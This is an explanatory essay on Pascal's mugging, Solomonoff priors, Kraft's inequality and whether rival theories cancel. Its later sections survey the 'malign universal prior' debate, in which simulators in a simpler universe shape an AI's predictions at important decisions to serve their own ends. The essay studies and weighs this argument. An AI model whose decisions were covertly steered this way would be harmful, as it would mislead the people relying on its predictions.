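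The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability you would give the disaster without the argument. For a collider, X covers every way the machine could destroy the Earth, so we can't assume this probability is tiny. The mugger's story, by contrast, is one detailed possibility among a vast number. At most a billion mutually exclusive stories can each have a probability of 10^-9, so even if our reasons for dismissing his story fail, the remaining probability must be divided among it and all the others.

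Errors in measuring description length are harder to dismiss. Hutter lists among the basic properties of K that we can approximate it only from above. We can find shorter and shorter programs for a theory, but we have no general way to prove that we have found the shortest. Suppose we think that the mugger's clause adds 300 bits to the law, but there is one chance in a thousand that it adds only 200. Its expected weight, relative to the law, is then at least

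10^-3 × 2^-200, or about 6 × 10^-64

which is about 10^27 times as large as 2^-300.

This error makes no difference to someone who caps utility at 10^15 lives, since the promise is still worth less than 10^-48 of a life, or to someone with no cap, since a promise of a googolplex lives outweighs either probability. But with a cap of 10^80 lives, the promise's value rises from about 5 × 10^-11 of a life to about 6 × 10^16 lives. A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the length of a program would then be enough to make you pay, unless it equally raised the probability of theories that reward you for keeping the money.

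## How many rival theories fit the same evidence, and whether they cancel

Evidence can't separate a look-alike theory from the ordinary law, because both predict everything you have observed. Infinitely many such theories fit any finite record, and they could together hold a large share of the probability even if each one's share is negligible. They could also favor opposite choices, with some predicting a vast benefit if you hand over your five dollars and others predicting one if you keep the money.

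### Counting the rivals

The weights of all these theories have a finite sum. A universal machine that reads coin tosses decides for itself when a program is complete, so no program is the opening segment of another. Programs with this property are self-delimiting. Two of them can never both open the same run of tosses, so their chances add up like the chances of different numbers on a die:

sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p ≤ 1

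By Kraft's inequality, if no program is the start of another, the programs' weights add up to at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. A fifth program can't be added, because any other string of bits either starts with one of these four or is the start of one.

The inequality also limits the total weight of the look-alikes we can build from the law in the million-bit example. Each consists of the law's 1,000 bits followed by a self-delimiting clause q, so its weight is 2^-1,000 × 2^-|q|. Because the clauses obey Kraft's inequality, all these look-alikes together weigh at most 2^-1,000, the same as the law. The look-alike with the stranger's promise has only 2^-300 of the law's weight, but the chance that one of the clauses is true could be as high as one half. Most clauses have nothing to do with your five dollars and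 might, for example, add a moon to a planet beyond the range of any telescope.

Other rivals may not contain the law at all. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, covers every program that prints a finite string x and stops:

sum of 2^-|p| over programs that print x and stop ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(x)

The constant c depends on the machine but not on x. The theorem holds because a string with many programs must also have a short one. Suppose that the programs for x together weigh 2^-n. All weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 2^n strings can weigh that much. A computer can run every program in turn and list each string when the programs found for it reach that weight. We can then identify x by its place in the list, which takes about n bits. (We also need some bits to specify n, but a more careful code reduces the extra to a constant.)

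It follows that only so many programs can be nearly as short as the shortest. A program at most k bits longer weighs at least 2^-(K(x) + k). If there are N of them, then

N × 2^-(K(x) + k) ≤ 2^(c − K(x)), so N ≤ 2^(k + c)

If c is 10, at most 2^310 programs lie within 300 bits of the shortest. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but allows twice as many rivals, so the rivals can weigh up to about a thousand times as much as the best theory. This limit is the same however long x is. Many of these programs are not real rivals, because a program can read 50 bits and ignore them, which gives 2^50 versions of a single theory.

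The theorem doesn't apply directly to M(x), which counts programs whose output merely begins with x. A program that prints zeros forever fits a row of a million zeros without specifying the row's length, whereas a program that prints the row and stops must specify it. Among programs whose output begins with x, no constant limits the ratio between the total weight and the weight of the shortest one. But for a record of n bits, the ratio is at most about 2^(K(n) + c), and the number of programs within k bits of the shortest is at most about 2^(k + K(n) + c). The total weight of the rivals relative to the shortest program can therefore grow with the record, but only very slowly, since K(n) is no more than about 63, ignoring constants, even for a century of sensory data.

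### Whether opposite promises cancel

When Yudkowsky first described the mugging, a commenter replied that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause nearly infinite suffering if we live in a badly programmed simulation. The commenter types them anyway, because typing them could also prevent that suffering, and nothing we know favours one possibility over the other. Similarly, for every theory on which paying the mugger saves a googolplex people, there is a corresponding theory on which refusing saves them.

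The symmetry is only approximate. A short program can take any theory and swap the consequences of paying with those of refusing. If the swap takes s bits, the resulting mirror theory is at most s bits longer than the original. Swapping again restores the original, so the mirror is also at most s bits shorter. The two weights therefore agree to within a factor of 2^s, which is far from exact cancellation. If the mirror is one bit longer, half the original's weight is left uncancelled.

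A theory and its mirror would not cancel even if their probabilities were much closer. Suppose that each has a posterior of about 2^-300 and that the two posteriors differ by only one part in a googol. With a googolplex lives at stake, the difference in expected lives is still about 10^(10^100 − 190). Yudkowsky made essentially this argument. He asked whether an AI that calculated the probabilities without wanting them to be equal could rely on them being exactly equal. If not, he argued, the tiny differences would dominate every decision.

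A prior with exact symmetry would cancel too much. Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, every act leads to the same mixture of outcomes, so the agent has no more reason to eat a fresh egg than a rotten one. To avoid this, the symmetry would have to hold for outlandish theories and fail for ordinary ones, and we would need a rule for telling them apart. The rule would also have to specify the order in which terms are added, because regrouping the terms of a series that has no sum can change the answer.

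The mugger's words also disturb the symmetry. Strangers keep their promises somewhat more often than chance, and one commenter imagined a mugger who had robbed you of small sums before and had always kept his word. Others thought the mugger's words count against him. Someone with unlimited power has little use for five dollars, and someone willing to kill so many people may well be lying about what would stop him. In one example, a single person among seven billion knows a password that can destroy an AI. If a man claims to be that person, refuses to prove it and demands 20 dollars, he may be less likely than the average person to know the password.

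Such arguments may persuade you that the mugger's words are evidence against paying, but they can't make the words irrelevant, because the considerations for and against paying would have to balance to about a googol decimal places. If you are unsure which way the evidence points, you should average over the possibilities, and the average will almost certainly not be zero.

### Many gods

Pascal's Wager faces a similar dispute. According to the many-gods objection, a god might reward doubters and punish believers, so the possibility of a reward gives you no more reason to believe than to doubt. A commenter on the mugging called this a non sequitur. If you are playing a game in which you win a lottery ticket by choosing 1 and lose by choosing 0, the games other people are playing at other tables give you no reason to change your number.

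This is right if the other tables ignore your choice, but the many-gods objection concerns gods who respond to it. If one table rewards you for choosing 1 and another for choosing 0, you need to know the prizes and their probabilities.

The objection works better against Pascal than against someone who uses finite stakes. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so expected utility can't rank a god with one chance in ten above a god with one chance in a googol. When the rewards are finite and equal, the more probable god is the better bet, however small the difference in probability. A defender of Pascal could get the same result for infinite rewards by adding a rule that we should prefer the more probable one.

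### Muggings without a mugger

*Pascal's Muggle* emphasises that the problem arises even without a mugger. An agent that considers theories on its own will find some in which its slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people, and these will dominate its decisions until it considers less probable theories in which the action affects 3↑↑5. One reader gave the example that sending them five dollars through PayPal will prevent the torture of 3↑↑↑3 people, a theory you could have thought of before anyone mentioned it.

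If nobody has made a promise, no testimony favours a theory over one that predicts the opposite outcome, so only program length makes one more probable than the other. Which program is slightly shorter, the one in which typing Q saves the world or the one in which it destroys the world, may depend on the universal machine. The decision of an agent with unbounded utility would then depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. The mugger only draws attention to one of these theories and adds a little evidence for it.

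A cap on utility makes cancellation less important, though it may still be needed. When we capped utility at 10^15 lives, the mugger's theory was worth at most 5 × 10^-76 of a life. But we should also add the other look-alikes in which your decision matters. Suppose that such a clause needs at least 100 bits to single out your choice about this stranger. By Kraft's inequality, all clauses that start with those bits have at most 2^-100 of the law's weight between them. Even if every one of them favoured paying, they would be worth at most

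2^-100 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^-16 lives

which is far less than five dollars can do elsewhere. A more general clause, such as one that rewards every gift to a stranger, might need only 40 bits. Clauses of that kind could be worth about 900 lives if they all pointed the same way. To keep them from outweighing a thousandth of a life, we would have to show that they cancel to about one part in a million. With a cap of 10^80 lives, even the 100-bit clauses could be worth 8 × 10^49 lives.

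A low cap therefore protects you from any single mugger, but how well it protects you from all such theories at once depends on the length of the shortest program that can pick out what you are about to do.

### Counting the people who receive false offers

Ordinary fraud is a much more probable rival to the mugger's story than any of these theories. We can estimate its probability by counting people instead of programs.

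If the lottery in which impostors steal identity cards has 10^12 people and one winner, and an impostor visits one person in 10^6, there are about a million false offers and one true one. Handing over your card is then worthwhile only if the prize is more than about a million times what you would lose if the card were stolen. If a stolen card costs you 50 dollars, the prize must be more than about 50 million dollars.

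Evidence reduces the number of people in your position. Suppose the real official has a badge that only one impostor in a thousand can copy. Among people who see a badge, about a thousand have false offers and one has the true offer, so a prize of 50,000 dollars is enough. But if one person in a billion hallucinates both the official and the badge, another thousand people have false offers, and a badge that is harder to copy would not eliminate these.

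This calculation assumes that somebody has won the lottery, but there may be no genuine mugger's offer in any world. The odds that the offer is genuine therefore depend both on how many false offers are made in worlds with an honest mugger and on how much weight those worlds have compared with worlds containing only frauds. If the honest mugger's world takes 300 extra bits to describe, the second comparison lowers the odds by another factor of about 2 × 10^90. The coding theorem limits the total weight of all the worlds, and the lottery calculation shows how to divide each world's weight among its inhabitants.

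### Agents who simulate us

All the look-alikes so far contain the ordinary law, so they take more bits to describe than the law does. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano described a rival that might take fewer, in which agents in a simpler universe simulate us. He argued that much of the Solomonoff prior's weight may belong to theories of this kind. An index of *Malign Prior Arguments* on the forum LessWrong lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025, including several that reject or play down his conclusion.

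The argument starts from the length of the ordinary theory, which has to specify the laws of physics, locate a camera and convert the camera's state into bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put it in quotation marks, where the rule does not apply, and add a single command that runs the quoted text as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program for our observations might run another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

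A universe with inhabitants may take very few bits to specify. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He estimates about 4 bytes for its rules in a favourable language, 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output from one of the cells. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and allows a range from 10 to 1,000 bytes. This estimate is a guess, because nobody has shown that so small a pattern would lead to intelligent life.

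Over a very long time, these inhabitants could learn that a short program describes their universe. They would then realise that their behaviour contributes to the Solomonoff prior and might influence anyone who uses it. They could look for the places from which a short program would most naturally read its output, such as the cells that were alive at the start, and control what happens there.

The simulators need to predict only the places where someone is using the prior for an important decision. They also prefer users whose universal machine gives a short description of the simulators' own universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes a passage in which Christiano calls this first step "getting our foot in the door". Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision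 in a thousand is important. On these guesses, the simulators can give the remaining cases 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight by ignoring everything else, which saves 30 to 40 bits compared with a program that has to specify such a case from scratch.

The simulators then predict your observations correctly until the decisive moment, when they change the output to suit themselves. A look-alike that departs from the law on a certain date normally needs extra bits to specify the departure. This program needs none, because the simulators' decision to depart from the law results from running the program.

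If the argument is correct, a theory of this kind could affect a choice even without astronomical stakes, because its posterior probability may not be small. We would also have reason to expect opposite promises not to cancel, since the departures from the ordinary law would serve someone's purposes.

### Objections to the simulators' influence

The simulators may have conflicting purposes, so their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that a universe's weight falls so quickly with the length of its program that one simple universe may dominate, and that different simulators will care about different decisions. Even if a hundred equally simple universes disagreed about a decision, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and gain a hundredth of the influence on average. They might also reach a bargain without communicating, by predicting one another's behaviour, but that would be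 another assumption about agents we know nothing about.

A more technical dispute is whether the simulators could control the output at all. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* contains an exchange between Christiano and a critic who argues that they could not, because nothing that happens inside a simulated universe reveals what the machine prints. In the critic's example, the machine has 80 possible situations, and in each it may print a 0, a 1 or nothing. The inhabitants have no evidence about which of the 3^80 combinations is correct, and guessing one takes about 127 bits. The critic adds that each further step in the story replaces sensible goal-directed behaviour with a lucky guess. Each guess may take only a few bits, but together they could need as many bits as writing the desired behaviour directly into the program.

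Christiano replies that the simulators don't have to guess correctly in every case. They can use many possible outputs at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern or by producing particles with unprecedented energies. Their chance of success may be tiny, but he thinks it is far larger than the chance that a randomly chosen output rule happens to read one camera on Earth. An attempt also need not take many resources. If a civilisation makes one only 1 per cent of the time, that adds about 7 bits.

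The reply is right that the ordinary theory also needs bits to specify its output rule, but it doesn't establish which theory needs fewer. The critic's objection is stronger against the final step, because simulators who can't see the output may not know how to change it to their benefit. They would also risk ending the simulation that gives them any influence.

The simulators also need to know how other civilisations will use a prior that nobody can compute. If the simulators' universe is computable, they can only approximate the prior, and the theories inside their approximation may contain agents who use an even cruder one. It is unclear how these layers affect one another. Simulating so many civilisations would also take resources that the simulators could use for other things they value.

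A prior that penalised long running times, like the one Yudkowsky considered in 2007, would give less weight to simulators who need billions of years to evolve, but also to our own universe.

### Recent doubts about the argument

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth 2025), Cole Wyeth accepts that the prior does not take into account that a thinking being is making the predictions. Under the prior, the observations could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the ordinary theory needs extra bits to specify that they come from an agent's sensors. The simulation theory needs fewer extra bits if the simulators care only about decision-makers, because that interest already provides much of the specification. Wyeth used to think the argument failed because, if weighing theories properly gave the simulation significant weight, we should take it seriously,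 and nobody would have been manipulated.

Wyeth quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which the two universes have the same laws. The theories then have roughly these lengths:

- ordinary theory: laws + our starting conditions + our location
- simulation: laws + the simulators' starting conditions + the location of one simulation

If specifying a location takes about the same number of bits in each universe, one simulated Earth has about as much weight as the real one, and a trillion of them together have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations often run such simulations. Otherwise, the program would need extra bits to specify a civilisation that does.

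Wyeth also argues that moments simple enough for a short program to pick out become rarer over time, so the simulators lose some weight each time one passes without the predicted interference. They lose it very slowly, for the same reason that theories in which the sun fails to rise on some remote but easily described date keep their weight. Wei Dai adds that the simulators could restart their simulations from the real, undisturbed history, so their total weight need not fall.

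The limit on the prior's total error, which some of its defenders cite, does not restrict when the errors occur. In the million-bit example, the limit was 1,000 bits of extra log loss. Giving a probability of only 1 per cent to what actually happens adds less than 7 bits, so the limit would allow about 150 such errors, and they could all occur when an important decision depended on the prediction.

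Rough figures suggest that the two theories are close in length. If both need about the same number of bits for our laws of physics, specifying the simulators' universe adds about 128 bits to their theory on Xu's estimate, and concentrating on important decisions saves 30 to 40. To match its rival, the simulator theory must save another 90 to 100 bits on finding and reading the right sensor. This is conceivable, since locating one person took 111 bits on Hutter's figures. But a different universal machine could change any of these numbers by more than the difference between the two theories, and at the top of Xu's range, 1,000 bytes, the simulator theory would be thousands of bits longer than its rival.

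Wyeth lists further requirements, including that intelligent life evolves fairly early in the simulators' universe and that it cares a lot about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". He compares the argument with the claim that you should believe in God because a universe made by a thinking being is more likely to contain one like you. This comparison is a reason not to take the simulators for granted, but it does not establish how large their penalty is in bits.

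David Matolcsi argues that the simulators should hardly affect our choices even if they are probable. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (Matolcsi 2024) imagines a truthful AI that predicts whether the president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation. The AI concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by beings who favour the aliens, so it predicts that the president will approve only if humanity gives in. Matolcsi thinks the mistake was to ask for a probability alone. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real decision affects 10^12 times as much. The theory that your decision is real then has a probability of about one in a million, but it contributes about a million times as much to the expected utility as the theory that your decision is simulated, so you should act on it.

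In this case, the ordinary theory is improbable and has the larger stakes. The simulators could try to reverse this by promising an enormous reward in their own universe. Matolcsi replies that if their universe is that large, the decisions of people who really live there matter even more. But if utility is unbounded, this comparison can continue indefinitely, because someone can always propose a larger universe outside that one.
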